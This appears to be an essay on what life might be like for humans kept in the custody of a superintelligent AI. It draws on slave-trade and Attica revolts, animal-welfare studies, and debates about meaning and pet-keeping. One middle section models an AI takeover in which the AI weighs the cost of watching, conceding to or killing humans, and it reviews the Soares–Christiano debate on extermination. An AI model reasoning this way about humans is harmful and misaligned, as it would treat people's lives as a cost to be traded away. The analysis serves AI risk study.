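Slave traders responded to revolts by roughly doubling their crews rather than treating captives better, and captains bought people from different regions to make it harder for them to organise. Nearly all the revolts failed, but preventing them made voyages more expensive. Richardson estimates that without resistance, traders would have shipped about a million more Africans across the Atlantic. Resistance therefore protected many people who had not yet been captured, but probably made conditions worse for those already on board.

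The history of resistance to the slave trade is only partly encouraging for humans under AI. If resistance meant that keeping humans took more resources, an AI might keep fewer of them. Those it chose not to keep might have nowhere to live, unlike the Africans who stayed in Africa because resistance made shipping them too expensive for traders.

The uprising at Attica prison in New York State in September 1971 led to concessions, killing and harsher control within a few days. According to the New York State Special Commission on Attica (1972), it began almost spontaneously, out of small misunderstandings on top of serious grievances. In under two hours the rebels had taken 42 officers and civilians hostage, and 1,281 prisoners had gathered in one yard. The prisoners quickly appointed their own security guards, set up a loudspeaker system, and listed their demands and the outsiders they wanted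 as observers.

The state's corrections commissioner, Russell Oswald, broke with his profession's custom by negotiating in the yard while the prisoners still held hostages. The state offered 28 reforms. According to a New York State Museum exhibition, Herman Badillo, a congressman who was there as an observer, took them as evidence that the men wanted decent conditions rather than escape. But the state refused amnesty for crimes such as assault and homicide, and a guard whom prisoners had struck on the first day had died. The prisoners rejected the offer.

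Most of the prisoners later told the commission that they would have accepted the state's offer but had been afraid to speak against their spokesmen. Many also doubted that the state would keep its promises once it had the hostages back. On 13 September the police stormed the prison and fatally wounded 39 people, including ten hostages, in 15 minutes of gunfire. Officers then beat prisoners in reprisal, and the state moved 947 men to other prisons. The following April it enacted several reforms that a separate committee had proposed. The uprising very likely contributed to this.

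These cases are limited evidence about AI because the two sides were equally intelligent and the keepers' advantage was in weapons. The keepers also had reasons for restraint that an AI might not have, since slave traders lost money when captives died and New York's officials answered to courts and voters. An AI keeper's response would probably also depend on how much it stood to lose from each option.

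### Comparing the keeper's costs

Suppose humans would have a chance *p* of resisting successfully if the keeper did nothing, and successful resistance would do damage *D*. The expected damage is then *p* × *D*. A precaution that uses resources of value *C* and lowers the chance to *q* is worth taking if *C* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *D*. Among several precautions, the keeper should choose the one with the lowest *C* + *q* × *D*, which is the value of the resources used plus the expected damage that remains.

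The numbers in this example are invented. With a small capability gap, the AI has 1,000 units of resources and would lose all of them in a successful revolt. The chance of a successful revolt is 5% if the AI takes no precautions. Close watching uses 30 units and lowers the chance to 1%, while concessions use 15 and lower it to 2%. Killing everyone removes the risk but takes 25 units of fighting, and the AI loses another 300 if it still needs human workers.

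In an example where the gap between the AI and humans is very large, the AI has a million units of resources, and humans left alone have a one-in-a-billion chance of taking them. Watching the humans uses 1 unit, making concessions uses 10 and killing them uses 0.1. Either watching or killing them reduces the risk to almost nothing. But if unwatched humans could build a rival AI, their chance might be one in a thousand, and concessions might only halve it.

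| Situation (invented numbers) | Leave alone | Watch | Concede | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, AI needs human workers | 50 | 40 | 35 | 325 |
| Small gap, AI does not need them | 50 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Very large gap, humans cannot build a rival AI | 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Very large gap, humans could build a rival AI | 1,000 | 1 | 510 | 0.1 |

While the gap between humans and the AI is small, the threat of revolt is equivalent to losing 5% of everything the AI has, so the AI has a strong reason to act. It makes concessions if it needs people and kills them if it doesn't. Resistance could therefore leave humans much better or much worse off than kept animals, depending mostly on whether humans are still useful.

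If the AI is vastly more powerful than humans and no rival AI is possible, guarding against human resistance is worth a billionth of its resources. Leaving humans alone then takes the least effort, and their ability to organise hardly affects how the AI treats them. A use for their land, or a slight liking for them, would affect its treatment of them far more.

An AI that might face a rival AI could lose a lot by leaving humans unwatched. But watching them would leave it only 0.9 units out of a million worse off than killing them. If it valued living humans at even 0.9 units, it would watch them rather than kill them.

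This comparison ignores how the AI's capabilities might change over time. If the AI expected to be far more capable next year, it could make concessions now and withdraw them later. Humans would know this, and like the prisoners at Attica they might refuse a good offer because nothing would hold the other side to it. The same problem would arise if they tried to bargain without using force. Harsh treatment meant to prevent a revolt could also give people more reason to revolt, which might partly defeat its purpose.

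### Would killing be easier than watching?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he thinks an AI that did not care about humans at all would find it easier to kill them than to keep them alive and monitor them. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be dangerous to the first even if people by themselves were not. To prevent this without killing them, the AI would have to monitor them well enough to stop every attempt, while they tried to subvert the monitoring.

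Zoos sometimes make a similar choice when an animal gets out. After chimpanzees escaped at Furuvik in December 2022, the zoo recaptured three and shot four, according to TRT World's *Escaped chimpanzees put back in enclosure in Sweden, some shot dead* (2022). One of those it shot was Santino, whom it had earlier castrated in the hope of making him less aggressive, as Scientific American reported. In BBC's *Sweden Furuvik zoo*, the zoo says that trying to tranquillise the animals would have put people's lives at risk, while Osvath, who knew them well, insists that they posed no real danger. Either way, the zoo had little time and no safe way of controlling loose chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might seldom face those limits with humans.

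In reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another reply suggested that several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. Christiano was more worried about weak AI, which might kill many people during a takeover because it had no other sure way of stopping them.

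Soares answered that the post was only about an AI with no interest in humans. For such an AI, Soares's conclusion can hold even if watching humans takes almost no resources, because the AI gains nothing from living humans and has no reason to use any extra resources to keep them. If the AI has even a slight interest in their survival, Christiano's figures imply that human resistance would not be a good enough reason to kill them. So for a very capable AI, the disagreement is mostly about what the AI would care about, and humans' ability to fight matters little.

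The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that an AI would domesticate humans, rewarding those who cooperated, because it would expect sabotage and generations of guerrilla warfare if it tried to exterminate them. It also assumes that the AI would need people to maintain its cables and cooling fans. This is plausible while the AI is only slightly more capable than humans. But it would no longer need maintenance workers once robots could do the work, and guerrilla warfare would threaten it less as it became more capable.

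Another argument is that resistance would make custody rare. People who saw an AI destroying their habitat would fight desperately. They might defeat it early, with relatively few deaths. If they lost, the AI would have learned that they were dangerous and would probably exterminate them or leave only a tiny remnant. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated.

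An AI that defeated humans in a war would not necessarily go on to exterminate them, because defeat would make them much less dangerous. At Attica, the police stopped shooting once they had retaken the prison, though over a thousand rebels were still alive. Survivors without armies or power stations would have little hope of building a rival AI, so the AI would have less reason to kill them than it had during the war. It might still kill them for other reasons, or because it overestimated the threat.

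If an AI kept humans, their ability to organise would probably affect what it let them do. A farmer has no reason to care which cows stand together, but an AI would have some reason to care who met whom, what people taught their children and whether they had access to advanced computers. How strict it was would depend on how well it could monitor them. If it could detect any attempt to build a rival AI, it could ban that and let people associate freely. A weaker AI might have to break up groups before it knew whether they were planning anything, much as slave-ship captains mixed captives who spoke different languages. An AI only somewhat more capable than humans could therefore be a much harsher keeper than one far more capable.

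## Do humans need meaning in a way that animals do not?

A keeper far more capable than humans could probably feed, house and cure all of them easily, and might have little reason to restrict what they did. Many people suspect that life under such a keeper would still lack something, which they usually call meaning. The word covers at least four needs: stimulation, or having enough going on; control, or being able to affect one's surroundings; purpose, or having something to do that seems worth doing; and a place in a story larger than oneself, such as the history of a nation, a religion or the human species.

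People can have some of these without the others. A prisoner with a good television has stimulation but almost no control. A man who spends his retirement rearranging a model railway has both, and may still wonder what the point is. A mother of small children seldom lacks purpose, whether or not she thinks about history. If animals need only stimulation and control, a contented zoo animal is no evidence that humans would be content with just those.

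### Boredom in caged mink

It is hard to tell whether a caged animal is bored or in some other bad state. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, mention a group of piglets that one paper called bored and another called apathetic, largely because of the same behaviour. They therefore devised a test to distinguish such states. A bored animal should want almost any change, so it should investigate everything, including unpleasant things. An apathetic animal should investigate little, and an animal that has lost its capacity for pleasure should lose interest especially in rewards.

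Meagher and Mason studied 29 mink on a research farm in Michigan. For about seven months, 16 of them lived in ordinary wire cages, 75 cm long and 60 cm wide. The other 13 had the same cage plus what animal researchers call enrichment, in this case a tunnel to a larger cage with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. The researchers then presented the mink with ten things, including puffs of air, bobcat urine, a scented candle and a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase. The mink without enrichment approached faster and stayed in contact longer, whether the things were unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. They also ate more treats, but no more of their regular food. They showed as much fear as the enriched mink, so they were not simply bolder.

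The main result has held up fairly well. Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, tested 20 more males and again found that, wherever the two groups differed, the mink without enrichment showed more interest. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, tested 30 males after seven months in plain cages, moved half of them to enriched cages, and retested them all a median of six days later. The moved animals spent less time touching the objects, although they approached them no more slowly and ate about as many treats. A state that fades within a week is more like boredom than a lasting change in temperament.

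Polanco and colleagues also pooled the data on all 79 mink from the three studies and found no link between this restless interest and repetitive behaviour such as pacing. If other carnivores resemble mink, a polar bear's pacing is weak evidence that it is bored.

Mink therefore seem to need stimulation, and a trough of water and some dog toys can provide much of it. Humans are presumably harder to keep interested, but a superintelligence could provide more books, games and places to visit than anyone could get through. Stimulation is probably the easiest of the four for a keeper to supply.

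### Working for food that is free

Many animals will work for food even when identical food sits in a dish beside them. Researchers call this contrafreeloading. In a typical experiment, a rat can press a lever for pellets or eat from the bowl, and it often presses the lever. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload* (Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere, 2024) lists studies of about two dozen species, including starlings, giraffes, pigs and humans. In nearly all of them, at least some animals worked for food that was also freely available.

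A need for information explains this at least as well as a desire to earn a living. According to Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, an animal works at the poorer source to keep its information about that source up to date, because in the wild it might suddenly become the best place to feed. This would explain why very hungry animals mostly take the free food, since eating is more urgent for them than gathering information.

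Animals may also press a lever for food just because it gives them something to do. *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn and Tarte, 1976) describes eight rats raised in either barren or enriched surroundings for 39 days and then moved to chambers with a lever and free food. The rats from barren surroundings soon learned to press the lever and kept preferring it to the free food, while those from enriched surroundings never learned. With eight rats the result is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with a general wish to earn food.

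Rothkoff and colleagues cite experiments that give better evidence that control matters. Rats preferred pressing a lever for food to getting it at the same rate regardless of what they did. In Seligman and Maier's experiment, dogs also coped much better with electric shocks when they could end them.

Pets are a harder case, because almost none in two studies preferred food they had to work for. Rothkoff and colleagues had 38 dog owners put half of each meal on a tray and hide the other half in a "snuffle mat", whose fabric strips the dog has to search with its nose. Over ten meals, only one dog went to the mat first often enough to count as preferring it, while 22 clearly preferred the tray. Most dogs were willing to use the mat first at least once. Cats were even less willing to work for food. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, Delgado,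 Han and Bain (2021) offered 17 house cats a tray and a puzzle from which they had to scoop food with their paws. None ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle.

Both teams suggest that domestication or a secure supply of food may have weakened the habit. White Leghorn hens, bred for laying, also contrafreeload less than the jungle fowl they descend from. If they are right, pets are a misleading model for the first humans in custody, who would arrive with the habits of people who had always had to work for things.

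The philosopher Tom Regan thought that an animal gains something by getting its own food. In Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?*, Angie Pepper quotes Regan's example of a captive wolf. Its keeper feeds it regularly, so its desire for food is satisfied. A wolf that gets its food through effort and ingenuity also has the satisfaction of doing what was needed together with its pack. Pepper infers that any sentient animal would rather achieve its goals itself than have someone else achieve them for it.

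The cats are evidence against such a general claim, but not very strong evidence. Delgado and colleagues note that cats will stop eating to hunt, so they may find scooping kibble out of plastic tunnels a poor substitute for hunting. Regan's wolf also gains several things from hunting (exercise, company, a problem to solve, control), and a zoo might replace some of them without letting it hunt. The example makes it plausible that a fed wolf misses something, but it doesn't show that the wolf misses having provided for itself.

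### Choice in a nursing home

The best-known experiment on control among well-fed humans took place in a Connecticut nursing home. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described it in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976). An administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, let each choose a plant to look after, and offered them a choice of film night. On another floor, 44 residents heard that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They also got plants and films, but nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the film night. After three weeks, combined ratings from the residents, an interviewer, and nurses who did not know the hypothesis showed improvement in 93% of the first group and decline in 71% of the second.

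Eighteen months later, seven of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as clearly significant, but published a correction because they had miscalculated the statistic. By a standard test, a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if the treatment did nothing. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors to each treatment, so anything else that differed between the two floors, such as a kinder nurse, could have produced the results.

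If the effect is real, it is mildly encouraging about custody, because tiny choices helped residents who still depended on the home for nearly everything. But they may have valued a plant so much because they had already lost control of most other things, so the experiment doesn't show that small choices would satisfy healthy adults.

In another study from those years, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Residents who could decide when the visits happened, or who at least knew in advance, did better than the others. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed them up after the visits had stopped, those residents had declined sharply, while the ones who had never benefited were stable. The groups were small, but this is some evidence that control that someone else can withdraw may be worse in the end than having none, and any control that humans had under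 an AI would be of this kind.

### Purpose and the loss of work

In the early 1930s the village of Marienthal, near Vienna, lost the textile mill that employed most of its people. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal"), a 1933 study by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, reports that about three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in work. The unemployed now had plenty of free time, and nobody confined them or told them what to do. Yet clubs lost members, and loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even after the library stopped charging for them. When the researchers asked men to write down how they had spent the day, the men could account for very little of it. Women, who still had households to run, could account for rather more of theirs.

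By the test used for mink, the villagers' response looks more like apathy than boredom. The mink in plain cages took more interest in everything, while the villagers took less interest even in free books. Meagher and Mason suggest that long boredom may turn into apathy or depression, so the difference could be due to how long each group was bored. Or people who lose their work may lose something that more stimulation doesn't replace.

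But Marienthal was also very poor, and poverty could explain much of this. The families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the apathetic ones had 19. People whom an AI kept in comfort would not worry about whether they could afford shoes for their children. Marienthal is therefore weak evidence about how being provided for affects people, although those who worry about AI and jobs often cite it.

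A study of refugees offers a better test because it separated work from income. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra, reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees living in camps in Bangladesh, who depended heavily on aid. Some got a simple paid job, others got the same amount of money without a job, and a third group got neither. The job improved mental wellbeing substantially more than the money alone. When asked, 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

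This is probably the closest existing evidence on people who are provided for, and it suggests that provision is not enough. The job gave the refugees a routine, a reason to leave the shelter and a feeling of being useful, but the evidence doesn't show which of these helped them. If it was the routine, a keeper could supply that without giving people a purpose.

The economist Dan Ariely and colleagues came nearer to isolating purpose in *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), an experiment in which students built Lego figures for money. Students built an average of 10.6 figures when the experimenter put the finished ones aside, but only 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them while they built the next. The pay and the task were the same. Seeing their work undone bothered the students, even though few can have thought the figures were useful. Humans often care whether a task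 is contrived, whereas a dog probably wouldn't care that someone had hidden food in its snuffle mat on purpose. A keeper that invented jobs for humans would have to deal with this.

Research on purpose and health is larger but harder to interpret. Aliya Alimujiang and colleagues followed 6,985 Americans in *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults Older Than 50 Years* (2019). Those with the weakest sense of purpose died at about 2.4 times the rate of those with the strongest, after adjustment for several other differences. But illness can weaken people's sense of purpose before it kills them, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule out that explanation. Even if purpose protects health, a superintelligence could presumably protect it in other ways. The study also counted purpose of any sort, so someone who lives for their grandchildren could score as high as a cabinet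 minister.

### Can an animal's life be meaningful?

Peter Singer thinks animals need purpose too. *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals* (Purves and Delon, 2017) quotes him on a sow that has food and a warm, dry place to lie down but still behaves repetitively. Singer takes this as an attempt to make up for a lack of purposive activity. He may be right about sows, but the mink studies are a reason for caution, because repetitive behaviour in them was not correlated even with boredom.

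Purves and Delon give a more careful argument. On their theory, a life has meaning when the individual contributes to something worth pursuing for its own sake through intentional action that takes some effort. To show that action is needed, they describe a "sleeping philanthropist", an heir who has spent his whole life in a vegetative state while his lawyers give his money away. His survival saves millions of lives, because a miserly brother would inherit if he died. Purves and Delon still deny that his life is meaningful, since he does nothing.

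Many animals can meet this standard. Chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea cross busy roads with adult males at the front and back and the females and young between them. Many other animals take risks to raise their offspring. Purves and Delon argue that animals don't need to reflect on their reasons for their actions to be meaningful, because humans don't either. A woman who hears a cry and pulls a child out of a pond without thinking has done something meaningful. An animal doesn't need a plan for its life either, since Martin Luther King's life would have been no less meaningful if he had fallen into the civil rights movement by accident.

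Thomas (2018), in *Can Only Human Lives Be Meaningful?*, separates purposefulness (pursuing goals) from significance (making a valuable difference), which this theory joins. Either is enough for a kind of meaning. Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union sent into orbit, did not choose to advance space travel, but her life was still significant.

Metz (2019), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of “Life’s Meaning”*, objects that both views, as they stand, imply that a dog could gain meaning by doing good even if it did so only to avoid being whipped. Metz adds that people try to make their children's lives more meaningful for the children's sake, but hardly anyone does this for a dog. Animals cannot tell jokes, discover fundamental truths or redeem a bad stretch of life by making something good come of it. Metz would rather call a helpful dog's life "impactful" than meaningful. Purves and Delon could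 reply to the point about children that people ought to care about meaning in a dog's life but have not thought of it. The disagreement among the three papers is largely about how to use the word "meaning".

For custody, it matters more whether lacking meaning is bad for the one who lacks it. Thomas thinks that meaning plausibly benefits only those who want it or would appreciate it. This distinguishes humans from animals, because most humans do want it. A human who finds life pointless is worse off if wellbeing consists of pleasure, because that feels bad, and also if wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, because their desire for meaning is unmet. For a pig, a lack of meaning is a separate harm only if meaning is good for an individual whether or not they want it, which Purves and Delon consider possible but do not try to prove.

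Thomas's distinction also shows that a significant life may be little comfort to the person living it. If an AI kept humans for research and learned something important from them, their lives would be highly significant. Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist who wrote about surviving the Nazi camps, imagined an ape that researchers puncture repeatedly to make a life-saving serum. The ape's life is significant in Thomas's sense, but few people would want that kind of significance, and Thomas would not say that it does the ape any good.

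### Could a keeper give people a purpose?

Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels describe the Culture, a rich and mostly happy society that superintelligent machines called Minds look after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, criticises the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) because the Minds do not need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". The Culture's citizens take part in its efforts to help less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do any of their jobs better and almost instantly. Yudkowsky thinks that giving people such roles to supply meaning will not work.

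Yudkowsky compares minds greater than human ones to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who musters the armies and defeats the witch while four children merely accompany him. Without Aslan, the children could have led the armies themselves. Yudkowsky objects to creating such minds now, beside people who would then stop being the main characters. He doesn't object to the minds themselves, and would like humans to grow into them gradually. In his view, if greater minds must exist, they should stay out of human affairs, or else the humans should have different emotions.

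Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is more hopeful about a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason to do anything else either. They would not need to exercise if a pill made them just as fit, and perhaps would not need to bring up their own children if a machine would do it better. Bostrom takes the loss seriously but thinks much would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities that people enjoy for their own sake.

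Bostrom also thinks some purposes would survive. People can adopt artificial ones, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole only by hitting it with a club. Other purposes require a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to speak at their father's funeral, a machine can't fulfill that wish by giving a better speech.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether an achievement is spoiled if someone else could have produced the result more easily. On the philosopher Ben Bramble's theory, it often would be, because a contribution gives meaning only if the good would not have come about as easily without it. Purves and Delon reject this with the example of Charles Darwin. They argue that his work made his life meaningful even though the world would have had the theory of natural selection anyway, since Alfred Russel Wallace had worked it out independently. This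 seems right about Darwin, who for most of the years he worked on the theory did not know that Wallace was close behind. It is less convincing about someone who spends twenty years on a cure that the keeper could have provided on the first day. If people are ill in the meantime, that person is wasting time that the patients do not have.

Purposes valued for their results are most at risk. Medicine, engineering and much of science would be lost, at least as ways of helping people. Friendship, parenthood, prayer, music and sport are safer, because much of their value depends on who does them. Losing first place to computers may matter little except to champions. Chess has stayed popular although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019 and said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be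 defeated".

Most people never come close to being the best at anything or change the course of history. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries in 2021 what made their lives meaningful, the most common answer was family, mentioned by a median of 38%. But work came second, at 25%, so custody would threaten a source of meaning that many ordinary people rely on.

Religious believers are a test of Yudkowsky's claim that humans need to be needed. They already think they live under a being that could do everything better than they can, and many say this gives their lives meaning. Yudkowsky notices the parallel and regards it as a flaw in Christianity, but it may equally be evidence that people can find meaning without being needed by the greatest mind around. Yet believers usually think that God loves them and made them for a reason, and they still do the cooking and nursing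 themselves. An AI that visibly did everything would be harder to live beside. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's advice about the playing field more than it supports his claim.

### The story of the species

Nothing in the animal evidence suggests that a mink or a wolf wants a place in a larger story. Wanting one requires looking at one's life from outside, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* treats as a human capacity that gives rise to many questions about meaning. Purves and Delon argue that a life can be meaningful without forming a coherent story, but a person can still want such a story and suffer without it, and the comparison with kept animals doesn't cover that suffering.

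Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the 1920s, but would say little about the decades after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow settled on a reservation. He said that the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Yet in those decades the Crow had taken up farming, and Plenty Coups had travelled to Washington as one of their delegates. The philosopher Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), takes this to mean that the Crow had lost the way of life that made anything count as an event. A young man could no longer become brave in the Crow sense, because there were no more battles in which to show it.

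The Crow still had families and ceremonies, so their case suggests that private life may not carry on unchanged once a people has lost control of its future. A father who had been preparing his son to be a warrior now had to decide what else to prepare him for. Parents in AI custody might face a similar problem if they had expected their children to cure diseases or govern a country. The Crow had also lost most of their land, and hunger and disease had killed many of them, so the loss of a story was not the only cause of Plenty Coups's despair. He went on to farm, run a shop and urge young Crow to get an education, which suggests that people can start a new story under someone else's control.

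It is therefore hard to predict how much a population in comfortable custody would suffer from this. The harm would probably be worst for the first generation and for ambitious people, and might hardly affect someone whose life already revolved around children, church and football. A keeper could reduce it by leaving real work undone and letting people run their own towns, even if they run them badly. That would mean allowing some accidents and deaths that it could prevent. The keeper would have to care about what people do as well as how they feel, and people would still know that it could step in whenever it liked.

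## What makes people care for pets, and how well does it protect the animals?

Most pet owners care how their animals feel, even though nobody pays them to. This goodwill makes being a pet sound like a tolerable fate for humans. If the goodwill comes from something specific to human evolution, an AI would probably lack it unless training produced something similar. It may also protect animals less well than owners think.

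### Infant faces

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of physical features, which he called the baby schema, makes people want to care for whoever has them. The features include a large head with a domed forehead, big eyes set low in the face, chubby cheeks, short thick limbs and a soft, rounded body. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, explain that Lorenz thought the response was innate and that dolls and animals could also trigger it. His best-known drawing compares a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese dog and a robin with a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole, which do not have the same effect.

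Experiments support much of this for human viewers. Glocker and colleagues edited photographs of babies to enlarge the eyes and forehead and shrink the nose and mouth. Viewers found these babies cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. For *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (2014), Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues edited pictures of humans, dogs and cats in a similar way. Children aged three to six looked longer at the more infantile version of all three. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, people rated human babies as less cute if they had just seen cute puppies than if they had seen plainer ones. This suggests that we judge the cuteness of puppies and babies with the same mechanism.

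It is less clear that the response is innate. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant faces. They found no research on whether this set of facial features has the same effect on other species.

Other primates look after their young for years, yet they hardly ever keep anything like a pet. *Heterospecific social behavior in primates* (Grueter, Roncin and colleagues, 2026) collected 427 records of primates interacting socially with other species, mostly by grooming or playing. If infant features were the main attraction, adult primates should have favoured young animals. But of 81 friendly interactions in which the other animal's age was known, 44 were with adults and 37 with young. The young may have been harder to reach because their mothers guarded them. Some of the attention was fatal. A baby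 howler monkey died soon after three spider monkeys took turns carrying it and one rested on top of it for half an hour while it cried.

*Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* (Herzog, 2014) found no case of a wild chimpanzee adopting an animal of another species. The closest example among wild primates is a group of capuchin monkeys in Brazil that raised a baby marmoset, but people were feeding that group every day. Intelligence and parental care therefore don't reliably lead to kindness towards other species, even in our nearest relatives.

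### The oxytocin study

In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues published a study in *Science* that seemed to explain why people bond with dogs in particular. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and babies, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent half an hour together. Among the pairs in which the dog gazed longest at its owner, oxytocin rose by about 130% in the dogs and 300% in the owners, according to the journal's news report. It did not rise in hand-reared wolves or in the people who had raised them. In a second experiment, female dogs given oxytocin through the nose gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' levels then rose. Nagasawa and colleagues concluded that dogs and humans had evolved a loop in which gazing raises oxytocin and oxytocin encourages more gazing.

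Two commentaries found problems with *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*. Fiset and Plourde (2015) asked why only some of the dogs showed the effect if it had evolved in the whole species. They were also astonished that a member of the research group had taken part with his own two dogs. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that oxytocin rose in women with either species but not in men. Women made up 82% of the dog owners and only 55% of the wolf owners, which could explain much of the apparent difference between dogs and wolves. The study also had only 11 wolves, and Kekecs and colleagues estimated that a reliable comparison would need 44.

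In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019), 20 women cuddled their dogs for 15 minutes, and oxytocin did not increase overall in either the women or the dogs. Eight of the dogs had clearly higher levels after the cuddle, but so did eight after their owner had ignored them and cuddled a toy dog instead. This may not refute the earlier result, because the researchers used a different laboratory method and found that stored samples gave inconsistent readings.

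The proposed loop is therefore unproven. But the women in the later experiment scored high on a questionnaire about attachment to their pets, so owners can be fond of a dog even if stroking it doesn't measurably raise their oxytocin.

### Parasites, hunters and parents

Caring for another species is odd in evolutionary terms, because the food and attention could go to one's own relatives. The psychologist John Archer thinks pets exploit a response that evolved for the care of children. In *Reigning cats and dogs* (1997), he compares pets to a small beetle that lives in ants' nests and gets the ants to look after it by imitating the touch and scent signals they use among themselves. On this view, pets are social parasites, though they don't exploit people consciously. Dogs and cats have become far more numerous than their wild ancestors, while research finds only minor health benefits for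 owners.

Pets are parasites in this sense only if their owners leave fewer descendants than they would without pets. Herzog found no study of how living with pets affects reproduction. But Archer's main idea, that pets benefit from feelings that evolved for children, does not depend on pets being parasites.

James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, emphasises our habit of attributing human thoughts to animals. In Herzog's summary of the argument, a hunter who could imagine what a deer was thinking would find it more easily, but would also be more likely to feel sorry for it. Bradshaw and Paul, in *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation in the evolution of Homo sapiens?* (2010), raise the possibility that empathy for animals was itself useful, for example because looking after a young animal might have been good practice for looking after a child. In Sun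 Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018), Bradshaw calls pet-keeping an intrinsic part of human nature, which neither usefulness nor cuteness explains. There is little direct evidence for choosing between these accounts. In *Pets in the Family* (2012), Serpell and Elizabeth Paul reviewed whether keeping pets was an adaptation and thought that few firm conclusions were possible.

All these accounts rely on a history that an AI does not have. It has no children, it has no ancestors that raised any, and it never had to hunt. If Archer is right, pets are also lucky that their keepers already had a response they could trigger. A puppy is born with a face that triggers this response, but humans in custody would have to look for something similar in an AI.

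### Societies without pets

Affection for animals varies between societies, which suggests that it is not simply part of human nature. Herzog describes a survey by Gray and Young of 60 societies, mostly small and traditional ones. People lived with dogs in 53 of them but regarded them as pets in only 22, and even in those they kept them mainly for work such as hunting and guarding. People fed dogs adequately and let them indoors in only seven societies, and played with them in three. They regularly beat dogs in 13. The Kiembu of Kenya keep dogs as guards and have no word for "pet".

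Tastes in pets also change too fast for genes to explain. Americans registered 2,526 Irish setter puppies in 1961 and 61,549 in 1974, and ten years later registrations had fallen to 7% of their peak. Herzog concludes that people have some inborn readiness to bond with animals but learn to keep pets mainly by copying each other.

Two findings support the other side, but both are compatible with Herzog's view. *Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership* (2019), a study of Swedish twins, attributes slightly more than half of the variation in who owns a dog to genetic differences. *Pigs as Pets* describes pet-keeping as very widespread, though apparently not universal, among foraging peoples, who often think of an owner and a pet as parent and child. In Sweden, almost anyone who likes dogs can have one, so genes that affect how much people like dogs will also affect who owns one.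 Someone with the same genes in a Kiembu village would probably keep a dog outside as a guard.

The most likely explanation for why people care for pets is that humans evolved a capacity for affection towards animals, and that culture largely determines which animals get it and how much. When people say an AI might keep us as pets, they usually imagine the kind of treatment that became common among ordinary people in Britain and America only in the last two centuries. Even human keepers have often not treated their animals this way.

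### Dogs and pigs

People also don't give the most affection to the animals with the greatest mental abilities. Pigs have learned to move a cursor with a joystick, and *Thinking Pigs*, a 2015 review by Lori Marino and Christina Colvin, credits them with many of the mental capacities found in dogs. Yet people slaughter more than a billion pigs a year, mostly at around six months old. US federal law has prohibited slaughtering dogs for food since 2018, except for Native American religious ceremonies.

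People tend to feel more for species that are more closely related to them. Bekoff (2020), in *Why Do We Feel Compassion and Empathy For Specific Animals?*, describes an experiment that found this by asking people to choose between pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species. But relatedness can't explain why dogs fare better than pigs, because the two are equally distant from us in evolution.

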